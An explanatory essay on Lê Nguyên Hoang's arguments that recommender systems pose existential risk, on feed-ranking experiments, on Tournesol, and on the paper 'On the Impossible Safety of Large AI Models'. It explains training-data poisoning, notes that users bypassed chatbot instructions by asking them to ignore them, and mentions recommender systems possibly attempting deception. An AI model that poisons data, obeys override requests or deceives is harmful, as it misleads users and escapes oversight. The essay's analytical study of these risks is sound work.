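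Studies of X, formerly Twitter, have found more. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users how they felt after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by the platform's engagement algorithm left them warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the feeds of 1,256 users and moved those posts up or down for ten days. This shifted the users' feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale.

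One of the newer studies also suggests why the Meta experiments found so little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already had it had no comparable effect, and neither change affected polarisation. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off may therefore miss effects it has already had.

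*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to Hoang's proposal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with Russell on the off-switch game, is a co-author. The researchers gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. Some participants kept the normal ranking and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

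Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 points, which would undo about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a better algorithm need not always shrink a platform's audience. But users reported somewhat worse experiences, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. People also knew no more about the news, even when the algorithm had added news to their feeds. This last result is a problem for Hoang's case, which depends on better recommendations leaving people better informed.

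These experiments probably miss part of the effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Changing a platform's algorithm for everyone would also give journalists, politicians and other creators a reason to post different things, which an experiment on a few thousand readers cannot detect. None of the experiments described here changed recommendations on YouTube, Hoang's main example, although Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles. The effects measured so far give a company good reason to improve its algorithm if it can do so cheaply. The evidence is far from showing that working on recommendation algorithms is the best use of an effective altruist's time or money.

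### Three "classical EA" arguments

Hoang made a different kind of case in September 2020, after the release of *The Social Dilemma*. In the film, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argues that social media algorithms are an existential risk. *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* (Grimes, 2020) asked Forum users what they thought. Pablo Stafforini replied that many of the effects were terrible but did not appear to threaten an existential catastrophe. Stefan Schubert linked to studies suggesting that people exaggerate the dangers of fake news and echo chambers. Hoang then offered three "classical EA" reasons to take recommender systems very seriously.

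He based one on the orthogonality thesis:

- An AI can be dangerous even if its goal is trivial, as the paperclip example shows.
- Recommender systems are today's most sophisticated maximisation algorithms, and may remain so.
- Therefore, anyone who worries about AGI should worry about recommender systems.

To support the second premise, he said that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommender systems than into GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. He concluded that saying "I don't see how recommender systems can pose an existential threat" was at least as invalid as saying the same about AGI. A commenter, Linch, objected that AGI can by definition do everything a recommender system can, and presumably more, so the case for worrying about AGI must be at least as strong. Hoang reworded the sentence and explained that he meant only that a maximisation algorithm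 might develop into AGI, and that nobody should judge an algorithm's capability by the simplicity of its task.

The clarified point is correct, but it removes only one reason for dismissing recommender systems and gives no evidence that they can do much beyond recommending. The argument therefore depends entirely on the second premise, but a company may spend heavily on an algorithm simply because billions of people use it. The comparison with GPT-3 is also less convincing now, since language models, rather than recommender systems, became the general-purpose systems. One of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested even used a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to classify the posts.

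Another commenter in Grimes's thread, ofer, gave better reasons for concern. A system that chooses posts for 3 billion people can act on the world in many ways, its owner wants it to plan for users' attention over a long period, and early attempts at deception might be very hard to notice. How much these reasons matter depends on whether recommender systems really plan. Vendrov thought the few trained by reinforcement learning could carry out complex new sequences of actions, but Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before.

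Hoang took his next argument from Yudkowsky, who thought the greatest danger of AI was that people decide too early that they understand it. YouTube received 500 hours of new video every minute, or about 82 years of video a day. Nobody can watch more than a tiny part of what YouTube's algorithm learns from, so nobody can know all the biases it picks up. Hoang concluded that people who called the algorithm unsophisticated might be making the mistake Yudkowsky described.

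This is a fair warning against dismissing the risk, but people who don't understand an algorithm also have no basis for calling it the greatest priority. Researchers can learn how YouTube's algorithm affects people without watching all of YouTube, by changing the recommendations and comparing the results, as others have done with social media feeds.

The third argument used an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. A risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one itself. In the case of recommender systems, its size would be:

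P(catastrophe | present recommender systems) − P(catastrophe | better ones)

Hoang imagined a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 during which everyone was preoccupied with political scandals. The virus would be the direct threat, but distraction would make it harder to stop. He considered recommender systems major risk factors because they distract billions of people, including some of the brightest, from the most pressing problems. He also pointed to Bill Gates, who had published about 450 videos on YouTube, presumably because Gates thought spreading good information was worth his time.

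This argument does not require recommender systems to be intelligent, and it answers Stafforini's doubt, since a risk factor need not be a catastrophe in itself. But it includes no estimate of the difference above, which could be large or close to zero, depending on what people would pay attention to if the recommendations were better. People followed political scandals long before YouTube existed, and Gates's videos are evidence only of what Gates believed.

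### Tournesol and a later hearing

Hoang and his collaborators set up Tournesol, a non-profit research project, to collect the data that a better recommender system would need. Contributors judge which YouTube videos ought to reach more people, and the platform bases its recommendations on those judgements instead of on clicks or viewing time. This applies Hoang's distinction between what people watch and what they would want to watch on reflection. On LessWrong, Hoang wrote that contributors can also rate their confidence in a judgement from zero to three stars. He was considering asking for a written comment with every three-star judgement, so that others could dispute it. He described the existing algorithms as "by no means a final solution" and hoped that the database would encourage research on better ones.

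Tournesol is a possible answer to the Netflix engineer's question, because researchers can compare any recommender system's choices with the contributors' judgements. But volunteers who rate videos for a research project are unlikely to be typical of YouTube's 2 billion users, and YouTube is free to ignore their ratings.

The case for prioritizing recommender systems came up again in 2024, in a short introduction to their risks on LessWrong. Its writer, who thanked Hoang for his comments, argued that these systems amplify existential risk because bad recommendations misinform the public and politicians, and misinformed politicians may then make catastrophic decisions about advanced AI. The writer also discussed "mute news", Hoang's term for important problems that go unnoticed because algorithms promote something else. For example, a report from the UN's climate panel came out at the same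 time as the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Paris Saint-Germain and received little attention.

The writer claimed less than Hoang had in 2020, suggesting work on recommender systems as a viable option for people who expected advanced AI to be more than ten years away. One reader was surprised that the post had attracted so little engagement and asked to hear from anyone who thought the subject a complete distraction. Most of the replies were sympathetic, but several raised tractability, the part of the case that Hoang had found hardest four years earlier. One commenter noted that Tournesol was struggling to grow, and another thought it was still immature, especially for videos not in French. A more concrete suggestion was to help the European Union enforce its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, because the team responsible was understaffed.

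## Why did he become critical of longtermist AI safety and its ties to AI labs?

In a 2021 post about Google and a paper he co-wrote the following year, Hoang mainly criticized AI companies and researchers who depend on them. In the post, he faulted effective altruists for neglecting the problem. Even so, both works clearly differ from *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, which was fairly friendly to the companies.

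In chapter 5 of that book, El Mhamdi and Hoang argued that nobody could slow AI progress by much, because companies and governments had too much to gain from it and many people saw a moral case for using AI in fields such as healthcare and energy. They concluded that anyone worried about AI should try to make the most influential systems beneficial instead of holding any one of them back, and cited OpenAI as making the same argument. Posting as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang told a reader that there was a compelling argument that fighting AI progress was morally wrong, and an equally compelling opposing argument for people who feared powerful AI.

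Chapter 7 described a race between AI developers as inevitable and said this limited how strict any safety rule could be. Its authors thought monopolies had some advantages, because they can plan further ahead and have more reason to invest in safety. They urged Google and Facebook to organise the discussion of AI ethics and to share their ethical dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code. They told a commenter that the companies had, in a sense, already started.

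### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. In *Google's ethics is alarming*, Hoang called the situation a worst case for AI safety governance. He believed Google was building the most sophisticated AIs ever made and would probably deploy them worldwide before testing them for safety or ethics. In his view, no outsider could audit them, and the company was now targeting the employees who raised concerns.

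He blamed the race for putting performance ahead of safety, as he had in 2019. But he now complained that there was far too little social or legal pressure to slow it down, and called the issue "vastly neglected even by EAs". He also seems to have lost confidence in the idea that a leading company can afford to be careful. Google had no monopoly, but he thought its systems were at least six times bigger than OpenAI's, and in his view this lead had not made it any safer. (He was probably counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, but Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its total on any one word, so the count exaggerates the gap.)

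Forum readers objected mainly to the video that came with the post. One called it sensationalist and said it presented Gebru's dismissal as a fact when Google said she had resigned. According to Google, Gebru had written that she would leave unless she was told who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. The same reader wanted to respond to other points, such as a comparison between Google's responsibility for searches that lead to bad medical advice and Boeing's responsibility for plane crashes. The reader found this hard to do with a video and encouraged Hoang to post text in future.

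Another reader thought the video reduced the story to two researchers fired for criticising AI. Google had wanted the paper to mention recent work on reducing bias in language models. Gebru had told colleagues to stop working on diversity documents because she thought they made no difference, and Google alleged that Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders. The reader took no side on whether any of this justified the dismissals, but said an honest account should include it. A third reader wanted Google's researchers to feel free to blow the whistle, but doubted that the team's founders were the right people for the job.

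These corrections matter because the video reached a large audience, but they don't undermine most of Hoang's argument about governance. Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, Google had the power to hold up a critical paper by its own staff. No one who replied disputed that outsiders could not audit Google's models, or said what effective altruists were doing about it. But Hoang offered no evidence of neglect beyond his own impression, and his claim that Google would skip internal tests was a prediction.

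### A paper on "impossible" safety

Hoang and seven co-authors then made the technical case against the companies in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which they revised in 2023 to cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. They argue that no one can make a large model both highly accurate and secure, because what makes it accurate also exposes it to attack.

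The first of these is data from ordinary users. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. All the books in the world have roughly 10¹³, and many are wrong or hateful. A billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in ten years, a hundred times as many as the books. Developers are therefore tempted to use whatever people write online. Half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media conversations, compared with 4% from Wikipedia. Some social media accounts are also fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.

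The second is size, because large models tend to do best when they have enough parameters to memorise their training data, including anything private in it. The paper returns to Turing's comparison with the brain. If only 1% of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses are needed for conversation, a program would need 10¹³ parameters to converse as well as a person. That estimate now looks too high, since models with a tenth as many parameters or fewer hold fluent conversations.

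The third is disagreement. People finish the sentence "vaccines are" in very different ways, and every version counts as a training example. This makes it hard to tell a malicious user from an honest one with unusual opinions.

Privacy is the simpler of the two problems that follow. The usual standard, differential privacy, requires that adding or removing one person's data should barely change what the algorithm is likely to produce. In its basic form:

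P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

If ε is 0.1, your data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 5, your data can make a result up to 148 times as likely, which is very little protection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want values far below 1. To achieve them, a developer adds random noise during training, which reduces accuracy more in models with more parameters. The researchers also say that even a small ε may not be enough, because the standard protects one user's data at a time, so a model could still learn about your illness from your relatives' messages.

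### Telling a fake minority from a real one

The second problem is poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. At each step of training, an algorithm works out how the parameters should change to fit each user's data better, then combines these changes, usually by averaging them. An attacker who can distort the average can therefore distort the model.

Suppose ten people each report a number, and one of them may be lying. Nine report 0 and one reports 10. If the person who said 10 is the liar, the honest average is 0. If the liar is one of those who said 0, the honest reports are eight zeros and a ten, which average 1.11. The algorithm receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is 0.56, which is off by 0.56 either way. Taking the median, which protected the copies of Bob in Hoang's roadmap, gives 0, which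 is exactly right in the first case but off by 1.11 in the second. Honest people often disagree, whereas the median worked for Bob because honest copies of the same program should roughly agree.

The paper proves a general version of this. For any method of estimating the average, there is a case in which:

error ≥ f / (N − f) × Δ

N is the number of users, f is the number who may be malicious, and Δ measures how far apart honest users can be. In the example, f is 1, N is 10 and Δ is 5, half the distance between the two answers.

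When honest users disagree about every parameter, Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With one malicious user in a thousand and a trillion parameters, the squared error in the worst case is therefore about:

(1/1,000)² × 10¹² = 10⁶

A million is the total error over a trillion parameters. If it were spread evenly, each parameter would be off by about a thousandth of the typical disagreement between users, which might have no noticeable effect. But the error might do a lot of damage if an attacker directed it at a single subject, such as the model's answers about vaccines. The theorem limits how well anyone can estimate an average, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm.

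Extending the result from averages to large models also takes a further argument. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that training a model securely is "very unlikely" to be easier than estimating an average securely, which is reasonable but is not a proof. The result applies to developers who try to learn from everyone. A developer who vets its sources carefully can keep many attackers out, but it then has much less data and loses accuracy, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues predict. "Impossible" in the title therefore means that a model cannot have both the highest accuracy and strong guarantees.

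The paper argues that even this picture is too optimistic, because it assumes that honest users provide good examples. Real people also write hate speech and spread false rumours, and a model that fits their data perfectly will learn to do the same. The paper considers training a model to reproduce what people already write a political choice in favour of the status quo. This objection would remain even if the security problem were solved. It is also close to Hoang's older point that what people do is a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

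### "Alchemical fixes"

AI companies did not claim that their models were secure in this mathematical sense. They tested the models, fixed the faults they found and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The paper calls these measures "alchemical fixes". The term refers to a talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because developers often know that something works without knowing why.

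Testing cannot cover everything people will ask. Every day, 15% of Google searches have never been made before. Small changes in wording can also give very different results. A study of YouTube found mostly scientific videos under "climate change" but largely unscientific ones under "climate manipulation", so an auditor who tried only the first phrase would have been misled. TikTok removed the hashtag #StoptheSteal, about the 2020 US election, but missed #StoptheStealing.

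Fixes may not last either. In 2018 Google addressed gender bias in translations from Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, but in 2021 the same problem appeared in translations from Hungarian. Developers gave chatbots such as ChatGPT hidden instructions to behave well, but users could get around them with simple tricks, such as asking the chatbot to ignore them.

The authors were a little less critical of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more reliable dataset. They accepted that it seemed to reduce harm but said it gave no guarantee. The paper's examples are good evidence against a company's claim that its model is safe because it passed some tests. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were overall, since the paper does not estimate how often the fixes failed or how much harm they prevented.

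The paper calls one kind of alignment research promising, namely teaching an algorithm which messages people consider desirable, perhaps by a vote, but adds that this still lacked a reliable method. Its authors thought the main thing missing was a large and secure database of human judgements, and they pointed to Tournesol as an attempt to build one. Hoang thus still had a research programme to offer, but he no longer thought companies should deploy their models while he and others worked on it.

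### A moratorium and a stalled paper

By 2023, El-Mhamdi and colleagues were criticizing other companies besides Google, including OpenAI, which two of them had cited as an ally four years earlier. They discussed the weaknesses of ChatGPT and Microsoft's New Bing, and cited a report that Microsoft had laid off an ethical AI team. They also complained that large models were becoming more opaque, and had to list the size of GPT-4 as unknown.

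They also questioned whether a race was unavoidable. The Chinese government, they wrote, seemed more interested in controlling conversational AI than in deploying it quickly. They cited, among other examples, Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot taken offline in China after it reportedly said that it dreamed of travelling to the United States. This weakens the argument that Western companies must hurry because China will not slow down, and is also relevant to Hoang's own earlier reason for ruling out strict constraints. Such censorship is still a poor model of safety, since a government that silences a chatbot for political reasons may have no interest in protecting its users.

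The paper ends with three requests. Regulators should presume that a large model breaks the law, for example on privacy or discrimination, until its developer shows otherwise to an independent agency. Scientists and journalists should scrutinize conflicts of interest much more closely. Developers should accept a moratorium on deploying and selling large models, though research could continue. The moratorium would cover any model with very many parameters that learns mostly from the data of very different users, such as YouTube's recommender system or ChatGPT.

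The first request relies on a comparison with aircraft, drugs, food and cars, which regulators do not assume to be safe. The comparison is fair about who should have to provide the evidence. But drug regulators approve medicines based on trial results, knowing that some patients will suffer side effects, and don't require a mathematical guarantee. If the theorem is as important as the paper claims, no highly accurate model trained on everyone's data could offer such a guarantee, and a regulator who demanded one would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban. A workable certificate would have to state how much risk is acceptable, but the paper gives no figure and does not weigh the benefits people would lose during the moratorium.

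The paper reported in a footnote that Google's approval system had "long" stalled it because one of its authors was also affiliated with the company. It cited a Reuters report that Google had told its researchers to "strike a positive tone", and compared this with the way tobacco, sugar and oil companies had influenced science. It described conflicts of interest as alarming throughout AI research and even more so in AI ethics. In 2019, by contrast, El Mhamdi and Hoang had wanted large companies to organise the discussion of ethics. The footnote gives a concrete reason to think that a company should not control what its critics publish, but it does not include Google's account or say what reviewers objected to.

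### Money and jobs

The same argument could apply to AI safety organisations that share funders or staff with AI companies. Hoang does not draw that conclusion in the Google post, and the paper's request to scientists does not mention effective altruism, longtermism or the movement's funders. No statement by him on these ties has been found, though he may have made one in his videos or in *La Dictature des algorithmes*, his book with Jean-Lou Fourquet. His documented criticism therefore covers the companies, their safety claims and the researchers who depend on them, but not longtermist ethics.

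Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of effective altruism's work, gave OpenAI a grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, later joined the company. A commenter on the Forum post *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* wrote that the conflicts of interest "literally could not run deeper". Another Forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, criticizes 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. It warns that skilled recruits may help the companies build more powerful models, and that the companies may use their alignment work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules.

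The OpenAI grant had defenders when Fowler brought it up in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. One commenter said that readers needed to know what the grant was intended to achieve, or they would conclude that the grant and the people who made it were bad simply because OpenAI was bad. But the commenter was puzzled that the foundation, in its justification, seemed to take seriously the idea that releasing AGI as open source could be compatible with safety. Good intentions are a fair answer to an accusation of bad faith, but they do not settle whether the money made AI safer, or whether a funder with a stake in an AI company can judge that company impartially.
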